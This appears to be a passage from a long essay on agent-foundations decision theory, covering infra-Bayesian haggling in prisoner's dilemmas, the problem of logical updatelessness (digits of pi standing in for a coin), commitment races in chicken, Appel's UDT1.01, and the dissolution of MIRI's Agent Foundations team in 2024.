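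This procedure works well in Demski's repeated Newcomb problem, where taking one box always pays $10 and taking both always pays $1. The agent may start with the hypothesis that taking both pays $11. It takes both, receives $1 and drops the hypothesis. Eventually it reaches the hypothesis that taking one box pays $10, which nothing contradicts. Under Demski's permissive theory, an agent could go on believing that taking both would have paid $11 in the rounds when it took one. A haggler doesn't need that counterfactual because it never considers what the other act would have paid in the same round.

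The post proves that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent earns at least the value of that hypothesis on average. It also reports that infra-Bayesian agents converge to FDT's recommendations in most Newcomb-like problems. Both results support Kosoy's claim that learning theory justifies many of UDT's verdicts. But the proof assumes that the agent can always return to its starting position and try again. An agent that faces MacAskill's bomb only once can't learn which box to take this way.

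### Two hagglers in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two hagglers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before: 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 0 for the cooperator, 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Each begins with the hypothesis that the other will cooperate while it defects, which is worth 3. Both defect and give up the hypothesis.

They then try slightly less ambitious hypotheses. For example, one might suppose that the other will always cooperate as long as it cooperates itself in every tenth round. This is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. It fails too, because the other agent is demanding about as much and their payoffs never add up to more than 4 in a round. The result depends on how fast each agent lowers its demand:

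- If they lower their demands at about the same speed, both reach 2 together and cooperate.
- If one is slightly faster, it may settle for 1.5 when the other demands 2.25. It then always cooperates, and the other defects in a quarter of the rounds.
- If one is much faster, its demand falls to 1 while the other's is still high. It can get 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so both will probably end up defecting.

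Two agents that both demand 2 still have to start cooperating in the same round, or each will contradict the other's hypothesis. The post's author gives them "password" hypotheses, under which the other agent will cooperate once this agent has played a particular sequence of moves. If both finish their passwords in the same round, they start cooperating and never have a reason to stop. The author expects this to happen if the agents have enough passwords of different lengths, but has not proved it. The agents may also rule out some useful passwords by accident while their demands are still too high.

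In her first comment, Kosoy made a stronger claim about haggling, that infra-Bayesian agents converge to Pareto-efficient outcomes, where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. While answering Dai's questions, she realized this was wrong, crossed it out, and apologized for being "overeager to share something half-baked". She did not find it surprising that two very different agents might both defect, since the original argument for cooperating with another agent relies on the two being similar.

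Haggling can also go wrong with three players, even when they lower their demands at similar rates. In an example from the post, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if Alice and Bob ask for 3 and Charlie asks for 1, or if Alice and Bob ask for 1 and Charlie asks for 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. With any other combination, nobody gets anything. All three start by asking for 3, then Alice and Bob both drop to 2 and stop there. Alice and Bob could have had 3 each, with 1 for Charlie.

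### Hagglers in Dai's mixed population

Dai asked what would happen if a CDT agent played among hagglers. In his puzzle, the CDT agents in a population of UDT agents do better than the rest and have no reason to change. Kosoy answered that as the agents lower their demands, some coalition becomes able to guarantee each member what it is asking for, whatever the others do. The coalition then keeps to the strategy that guarantees this, and the remaining agents go on lowering their demands.

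Kosoy describes the possible results for three players. The same reasoning applies to the population in which 90% of the agents cooperated for an average of 1.8 and the other 10% defected for 2.8, provided that the same agents play over and over and are now all hagglers:

- If all the agents lower their demands together, they reach 2 at the same time and all cooperate.
- If the 90% come down together and the 10% hardly come down at all, the 90% reach no agreement at 2. At 1.8 they can guarantee their demand by cooperating, because 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 even if all the others defect. The 10% eventually come down to 2.8 and defect.
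- If every agent comes down at a very different speed, each in turn reaches 1 and defects, so they all get 1.

A CDT agent could therefore become a haggler and still defect against the cooperating majority, as long as it was slow to lower its demands. In Kosoy's model of this change, the agent slowly learns which decision rule to use, while the rule adapts quickly to the game. She concluded that a CDT agent would switch to haggling in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. In the three-player game, she claimed only that some version of haggling is no worse than CDT, which would not necessarily give the agent a reason to switch.

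Dai found this plausible if the mathematics worked out. But if all the agents can choose their bargaining style, each would want to be the stubborn one. Kosoy recognized that this choice resembles a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. She said she was not sure what happens when a haggler plays chicken against a CDT agent.

Dai's original puzzle is also harder because his agents meet only once, whereas hagglers learn from repeated play. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* lists a similar case as future work, in which each agent meets new opponents every round and can inspect their memories. The author thinks this needs a new idea, because two agents who play only one round together cannot settle into lasting cooperation.

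### A rock that always drives straight

A haggler's results depend partly on its prior, and Kosoy holds that no prior is best in every game. She argued that this isn't a defect of her theory, because any theory faces the same limit. Suppose two drivers are playing chicken. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both swerve, they get 2 each, and if they crash, they get nothing.

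1. Against a rock that always goes straight, any sane agent swerves. The rock gets 4 and the agent gets 1.
2. Suppose that an ideal theory X leads to a unique outcome in every game. When X plays against itself, both drivers are in the same position, so they must do equally well on average. With these payoffs, the best they can do is toss a shared coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of 2.5. (If they play repeatedly, they can take turns.)
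3. So against X, a rock gets 4 and X gets only 2.5.

Dai replied that a rock is not a decision theory, so the example did not seem to raise the same puzzle. He had asked whether a CDT agent that could change its decision rule would want to, and a rock can't want anything. The two cases do differ, but Kosoy's argument works without the rock. A haggler that lowers its demands extremely slowly does have a decision rule. If X gives way to a player that won't move, it will give way long before the slow haggler does, and the haggler will get nearly 4. Some decision theories can therefore do better against X than X does.

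The argument shows only that no theory gets the best result against every opponent. Two rocks would crash and get nothing, so a rock does well only among agents that swerve. One theory might still have the best average result against some range of opponents, though someone would have to choose the range. It is also less obvious that an updateless agent should always swerve. If people put rocks on the road because they expect drivers to swerve, a policy of never swerving might lead to fewer rocks.

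### Does an agent need the right prior?

Dai also wanted to know how an agent should choose its prior for haggling. He said an answer such as "it's subjective/arbitrary" would be "pretty unsatisfying".

Kosoy replied that the prior clearly is subjective. She compared it to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program can express. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and no language is the correct one. She did expect there to be a right family of priors. Two priors μ and ν belong to the same family if, for some constant C,

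μ ≤ Cν and ν ≤ Cμ

so that neither ever gives a possibility more than C times the weight that the other gives it. She did not expect any member of the family to be uniquely correct. An agent with a given prior will tend to flourish in the universes that its prior makes likely, so no prior is best in all of them. She asked Dai whether anything was still missing.

Something does seem to be missing, because priors can have more lasting effects in bargaining than in prediction. If two forecasters' priors differ by at most a factor of C, enough evidence will usually bring their predictions together. But the difference between two bargainers' priors may determine which of them settles for 1.5 and which gets 2.25. Once they have settled, neither sees anything that contradicts its hypothesis, so the unequal bargain can last indefinitely. The rock argument suggests that some such inequality is unavoidable.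 Kosoy could accept that, since she had long allowed that a theory of rationality could be exact without having a single best rule. Dai wanted to know which prior an agent ought to have, and in Kosoy's view that question has no unique answer.

Dai was also cautious because, in his experience, a philosophical approach that looks close to solving a problem usually runs into new ones. He admitted that his scepticism had once "backfired spectacularly", when Bitcoin's inventor contacted him and he paid little attention. He had not studied Kosoy's mathematics in detail, but he noted that some people who had were less optimistic than she was. He was therefore reluctant to greatly lower his probability that UDT was a wrong turn.

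### Copies, and worlds worse than nothing

For selfish values, anthropic reasoning and source code, Kosoy relied on the theory that she and Appel set out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Its agents have preferences about which computations the universe runs. Such an agent may care only about its own experiences, but all its copies value each other equally. Kosoy thought a person who favours one copy over another is like someone whose present and future selves disagree about how long to wait for a reward. She expected a rational agent to resolve both conflicts by bargaining with itself. Anthony DiGiovanni would presumably reject the comparison, since he doesn't think it is a mistake for a person's earlier and later selves to want different things.

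The theory also forbids some preferences that humans seem to have. Roughly, an agent must never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. It therefore can't consider any world worse than nothing, and if it is selfish, it must consider death the worst possible outcome. Kosoy conceded that this was the strongest objection to the theory and every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

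*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with all of its mathematics, removes this restriction by changing a definition in the theory. A selfish agent with several copies previously had to care only about whichever copy was best off, but it can now have many different preferences about its copies. Kosoy had warned in 2023 that a repair of this kind might turn anthropic reasoning back into a matter of preference. If so, Dai's question about where those preferences should come from applies again.

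### Haggling after 2023

Kosoy later reviewed the haggling post, noting that she was hardly impartial because the author had written it under her guidance. She named the stable result of the procedure a "haggling equilibrium". A two-player game always has a Pareto-efficient one, but she didn't know whether this is true for more players. She called the argument that agents would reach such a result "pretty informal" and said nobody had yet stated even a rigorous conjecture.

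She thought researchers could complete the theory either by making haggling a requirement in its own right and finding efficient algorithms that meet it, or by showing that it follows from reasonable requirements on a single agent. She thought her theory of single agents was close to having at least the right form. But she was very uncertain what even the outline of a solution for several agents would look like, which brings her closer to Dai's view that games between UDT agents are confusing.

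Her research group has also made progress on single agents. *New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* announces a paper, with Appel as first author, on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents. A regret bound limits how much an agent loses by having to learn, compared with the best policy it could have followed. Kosoy had already pointed out in 2023 that a regret bound alone doesn't guarantee that agents will haggle.

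## Updateless reasoning about logic, and where it stood in 2024

An agent that pays in the counterfactual mugging chooses as if the coin could still land either way. This standpoint is easy to describe because the agent sets aside one observation and keeps everything else it knows, including how to calculate what each policy would earn. Setting aside a mathematical fact in the same way is much harder, and Wei Dai listed this as an open problem in 2023.

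### A digit of pi in place of the coin

The version below comes from *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts by Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. Before Omega knew whether the trillionth digit of pi was odd or even, it committed to asking the agent for $10 if the digit was even. If the digit was odd, it would give the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 had the digit been even. Omega now reveals that the digit is even and asks for the $10.

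Let q be the probability that the digit is odd. A policy of paying is worth q × $100 − (1 − q) × $10, which is positive if q is above 1/11. An agent that knows nothing about the digit sets q to 1/2 and values the policy at $45. Once it calculates that the digit is even, q is zero and paying loses $10.

The digit works like the coin so far, except that the coin could have landed the other way and pi could not have had a different digit. Under ordinary probability theory, an agent cannot be unsure of the digit. As Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, the dominant theories of rational choice assume that an agent can do every relevant calculation. Such an agent is certain of the digit before it meets Omega, so it will refuse to pay even if it ignores all its observations. An agent has a reason to pay only if its starting point leaves out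 the digit but includes enough mathematics to evaluate Omega's offer.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016), assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as the algorithm runs. An agent could choose its policy using the probabilities from an early step and follow that policy later. If the step is too late, the probabilities already reveal the digit, but if it is too early, they may be just as uninformative about what Omega would predict or how much each policy would earn.

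It is also unclear which facts the agent should ignore. If Omega asks about the third digit of pi, which is 4, it seems sensible to keep the $10. But someone who knows only the first six digits and expects to learn more would like to commit now to paying when asked about any digit she learns later. Otherwise she will do worse at this game as she learns more.

Appel proposes letting the agent's earlier self think about each question, but only for a time proportional to the question's length. It takes 13 digits to write a trillion and 16 to write a quadrillion, so a question about a more distant digit gets very little extra time, and the agent pays. If Omega asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent sees the answer at once and refuses to pay. Appel thought it fair to allow a week to answer a problem that took a day to understand, but not a hundred years.

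Appel points out that, oddly, the rule's answer depends on how Omega expresses the position of the digit. If Omega spends months expressing it as "1 + 1 + 1" and so on, the agent has time to calculate the digit and keeps its money, even though the digit and the payoffs are the same. The rule may still work well in practice, but it is one convention among many.

One reader thought the amount of calculation was irrelevant, and that the agent should ask whether Omega had secretly worked out the digit beforehand and whether it would really have paid. Cheating by Omega would be a good reason to refuse, but an agent that trusts Omega completely still has to decide which of its own beliefs to use.

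### Garrabrant's obstacle and some attempts to avoid it

Scott Garrabrant described the problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, under the heading "No Updatelessness for Computations". In his example, an agent can take $5 or $10. The agent knows a bit, b, that a much more powerful predictor doesn't know. If b is 1, the agent also receives a large reward, provided the predictor expects it would take the $5 if b were 0.

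Suppose the reward is $100 and the predictor gives each value of b a probability of one half. A policy of taking the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1 earns 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50 on average. Always taking the $10 earns $10. But an agent that knows b is 0 takes the $10 because it is worth more, and so never gets the reward. In Garrabrant's formal version, b is the truth value of a sentence in logic, the agent and the predictor each use a logical inductor, and there is a sequence of such bits.

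Garrabrant's other obstacle was reasoning sensibly about actions the agent doesn't take. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* considers whether solving that problem would also solve the problem of logical updatelessness. It proposes a partial substitute for updatelessness in which the agent works out what it would have earned with a different strategy. But the proposal assumes a trustworthy account of logical counterfactuals, so researchers still have to answer the question that FDT left open.

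Demski proposed a more practical approach in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses it to choose a policy for how to use the later results of a longer-running inductor. This deals with several of the standard problems, but Demski did not expect it to provide the insights that a real solution would. Someone also has to decide how short the first run should be.

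Researchers also hoped to make an agent forget the digits of pi by having it forget the axioms of arithmetic. *Universal Inductors* develops a version of logical induction for this purpose, in which the agent starts out unsure which theory is true. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this doesn't work. The inductor favours simple patterns, and a short program can print the digits of pi, whereas a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes a longer description. The inductor therefore predicts later digits correctly from earlier ones, even if it hasn't been given any arithmetic.

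### What else would be different if the digit were different?

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, goes further and argues that clean logical counterfactuals do not exist. A logical inductor contains traders that calculate pi in countless ways. Some use well-known algorithms or ones nobody has invented yet, while others work on encrypted data or check their own results for errors. To find out what this agent would do if a digit of pi were 0 instead of 1, Omega has to change the results of all these calculations, then whatever depends on them, and eventually all of mathematics.

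Omega could change only the calculations it recognises. But suppose that the digit is really 1, and that Omega rewards agents who would pay if it were 0. The post compares two agents:

- Agent A calculates the digit in an obscure way that Omega doesn't notice. In Omega's simulation it still believes that the digit is 1. It concludes that it is in a simulation and pays, so the real agent gets the reward.
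- Agent B calculates the digit in an ordinary way, which Omega alters. In the simulation it believes that the digit is 0 and refuses to pay, so the real agent gets nothing.

Omega has therefore rewarded one agent and not the other because they do arithmetic differently. The post concludes that the problem is unfair, and that logical updatelessness is about controlling the calculation a predictor runs rather than caring what happens in impossible worlds.

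The same post suggests a partial answer to how much an agent should forget. Suppose Omega will ask for $1 if a bit is 0, and will pay $2 if the bit is 1 and the agent would have paid the $1 had it been 0. Before choosing a policy, the agent may look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the main bit 75% of the time.

- If the agent always pays, it earns 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average.
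- If it pays only when the auxiliary bit is 1, it earns 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

So the agent should look at the auxiliary bit, but only if Omega keeps that bit the same when it imagines the main bit coming out differently. The agent should therefore learn everything that Omega will hold fixed, and choose its policy before learning the rest.

This is a good rule when a problem specifies what Omega will hold fixed. But to apply it to digits of pi, the agent has to know which other parts of mathematics would stay the same if one digit were different. That is the problem of logical counterfactuals, so the agent can't use the rule to avoid it.

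### Commitment races

When several agents try to predict one another, ignorance can be an advantage. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. In a commitment race, each agent wants to commit as soon as possible, before it learns what the others will do, but committing too soon can be disastrous. Kokotajlo argues that this can happen to agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and ignore whether someone's past aggression caused their poor options.

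Take the game of chicken again, in which a driver who goes straight gets 4 if the other swerves, the one who swerves gets 1, and a crash leaves both with nothing. Suppose that each driver can either commit to going straight or wait and see. A driver who waits will swerve if the other has committed. If both wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each gets 2.5 on average. If each driver thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will commit, the expected payoffs are

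- commit: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2
- wait: 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.75

Both drivers therefore commit and crash. With a little more thought, each might have realised that the other was making the same calculation. But each has a reason to stop thinking early, because a driver who realises this and decides to swerve gets only 1, while one who has not thought that far gets 4.

"Early" here refers to the order of reasoning, which researchers call logical time. Suppose one driver is a program that always goes straight, and the other is a program that simulates its opponent and chooses the best response. Even if the second program chooses on Monday and the first does not run until Tuesday, the first has moved earlier in logical time, because the second's choice depends on what the first does. An agent moves earlier by settling its choice with less reasoning, so that others can work out the choice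 and respond to it. In a comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Vanessa Kosoy suggests a more formal version for agents that search for proofs in increasingly strong systems, where the strength of the system plays the role of logical time.

One reader doubted that updateless agents could race, arguing that a program's code already determines its choice, so an agent that calculates its choice only discovers what it was always going to do. Martín Soto, a researcher who had worked with Demski, agreed that the choices are fixed but replied that neither agent knows them in advance. If an agent believes that aggression will make its opponent more likely to yield, it still has a reason to settle on it before thinking further.

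Another reader saw no good way to respond to a program that always goes straight, like the rock in Kosoy's example. If an agent swerves for such programs, its opponents will become programs of that kind, and if it refuses to swerve, it becomes a program that always goes straight.

A third proposed a compromise in which the agent first offers to toss a coin. If its opponent insists on going straight, the agent also goes straight just often enough to make bullying unprofitable. With the payoffs above, if the agent goes straight with probability s, a bully gets 4 × (1 − s) on average, which is less than the 2.5 from the coin toss when s is above 0.375. Soto shared the intuition, but asked why an agent would want to go straight after learning that the other driver will. He also pointed out that an opponent with a different idea of fairness might punish the agent for this policy.

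### Soto's trade-off between commitment and learning

In 2023, Soto and Demski tried to formalize logical updatelessness. They used logical inductors to build a framework in which an agent learns mathematics over time, then wrote the obvious versions of UDT within it. Soto presented the work at a symposium that September and shared a rough report. He had hoped to reconcile learning with the benefits of commitment, but later wrote that the framework had only made the conflict between them look more fundamental. The framework also left what the agent should update on as a "free parameter".

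Soto explained this conclusion for a general audience in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, published on 8 February 2024. He was answering people who expected superintelligent AI systems to avoid conflict simply by being updateless. His main argument is that an agent faces a trade-off with every piece of information. If it lets its actions depend on the information, it can respond better to its circumstances, but other agents may exploit this dependence, as a committed driver exploits one who waits. The agent may also lose the ability to coordinate with versions of itself that would have learned something else.

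Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can exploit this dependence too. If it doesn't, the agent must have decided in advance, when it knew less. An agent can choose to update on some things and not others, but it needs a prior to decide which, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

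Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness. He said an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, and responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and admitted he had exaggerated by describing such agents as scared of learning. He said the trade-off is about whether to let an action depend on a piece of information, which an updateless agent still has to decide using its prior.

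Soto's answer seems right. In the game of chicken above, both drivers can follow Yudkowsky's description perfectly and still crash. Each chooses the policy with the higher expected value by its own prior, and neither minds learning what the other has done, but their priors were wrong about each other. Yudkowsky might answer that sensible agents would not start with such priors, or would have better policies than the two in the example. Soto said he had found no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would arrive at beliefs that let them coordinate.

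He also disputed the idea that greater intelligence would be enough. As a Go system becomes more capable, it beats humans more easily, but it has no easier time beating a copy of itself. More capable agents can likewise find better ways to cheat each other as well as to cooperate.

A reader of Soto and Demski's report suggested that agents should ignore their observations when choosing a policy but take full account of their calculations. This would never discourage an agent from thinking, and it would still justify cooperation in many realistic cases. The agent would refuse to pay Omega over a digit of pi, but the reader was willing to accept that. The reader liked the idea of treating logic and observation alike, but was "horrified by the mess" it led to.

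Soto did not think there was a sharp line between learning a fact by calculation and learning it by observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's arguments against one. His more important objection was that an agent that follows the rule may meet others that don't, and they could gain by committing before they have thought things through. The reader replied that in bargaining, ignoring mathematical knowledge seemed more likely to cause terrible decisions than to prevent them. For most practical purposes, the reader's rule looks like the best of these options, although it gives up the claim that an agent would never want to change its decision rule.

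Dai discussed that claim in the same comments. Under sophisticated choice, philosophers' standard account of planning, an agent predicts what it will later do and plans around it. Such an agent never abandons a plan, so it is consistent in the usual sense, even though it refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Dai proposed a stricter test of whether an agent would keep its own decision theory if it could adopt any other. Sophisticated choice seems to fail this test, because before the coin toss the agent would change itself into one that pays.

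Another commenter thought people were asking too much of decision theory. He expected it to work for one player facing a game tree with known probabilities, but not to reduce games with several players to single-player problems. Soto agreed that there was a fundamental obstacle, at least in the way researchers model such games, but thought practical measures suited to particular situations might remove most of the danger.

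Soto also wrote in his post that a fixed, objective account of how computations depend on one another would help with counterfactuals. But he saw growing evidence that no such account should exist even in principle, because the answer depends on the concepts an observer uses. This is close to Demski's view that counterfactuals are subjective. Soto mentions that another researcher, Daniel Herrmann, wanted to drop both counterfactuals and updatelessness.

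### UDT1.01

Appel joined Demski and Soto's project in the winter before publishing *UDT1.01*, hoping to turn UDT into an algorithm a computer could run. Appel writes in the opening post that the attempt "didn't quite succeed" but got much further than earlier ones.

The post starts by showing how much calculation policy selection requires. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations at each step and has two possible actions. A policy specifies an action for every possible history. A five-step game has 31 histories at which the agent can act, so there are 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. A ten-step game has 1,023 histories and roughly 10³⁰⁸ policies.

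No shortcut to finding the best policy works in general, because for every policy, some possible environment rewards exactly that policy and punishes all others. Appel thinks this is why research on UDT had stalled. To make progress, researchers would have to consider only environments where an agent can learn, for example, who is able to predict it. Appel therefore settled for an algorithm that improves individual actions until it reaches a reasonably good policy, without trying to find the best one.

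An updateless agent also has to consult its past self about situations that its past self never considered. To find even one of the probabilities it needs, an agent using an ordinary logical inductor has to compute all of them together, because the inductor's traders can use the price of any statement when they bet on any other.

Appel solved this by picturing a hotel with infinitely many floors. Floor n holds the statements n symbols long. A trader betting on that floor may look only at prices on the same floor or lower ones, from the same day or earlier. The agent can then calculate the price of any statement by solving a finite number of finite problems. Traders carry their money upwards and decide how much to leave on each floor, so they can bet on infinitely many statements without overspending.

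This gives an early state of belief that a later self can question, which is a real advance on choosing an arbitrary day. But Appel describes several remaining problems:

- Traders can't use the prices of long statements to bet on short ones. This blocks some Dutch book arguments, including one that Appel had used to justify the agent's decision rule.
- A trader can spend a fraction of a cent to make the market say that an action has important effects on other situations. Such claims can lock an agent into bad decisions. Appel thought that auctions might prevent this, but had not worked out how.
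- The early beliefs about very distant statements will inevitably be "total garbage". The agent therefore needs to stop deferring to its early self in such cases and consult a later one.

Soto's February post mentions unpublished results of Appel's in which updateless policies are not very hard to compute and eventually get good payoffs. These results assume that the environment contains little information that the agent would be worse off learning, so Soto's trade-off rarely arises. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the series index still listed only five in December 2025.

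### The end of MIRI's Agent Foundations team

By the time these posts appeared, MIRI had changed its priorities. The *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that MIRI now aimed mainly to communicate with the public and change policy, though it would continue to support some technical research. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to a long halt in developing the most advanced AI. Neither reason shows whether researchers had understood counterfactuals.

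In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI said it had decided that "parting ways made the most sense". One reader was surprised, because the purpose of a halt to AI development would be to use the extra time, and this kind of research seemed an obvious use.

Demski also lost his job. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (8 August 2024), he wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change in strategy. Discussing the decision, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had not yet found funding but was returning to research.

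*Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, studies when an agent "tiles", meaning that it keeps its properties over time. Löb's theorem had caused serious trouble for earlier research on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. Stuart Armstrong had noticed that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, but he had not shown that they tile. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of UDT. These results help determine whether an agent would keep its decision rule, but an agent could keep its rule and still be using a bad prior.
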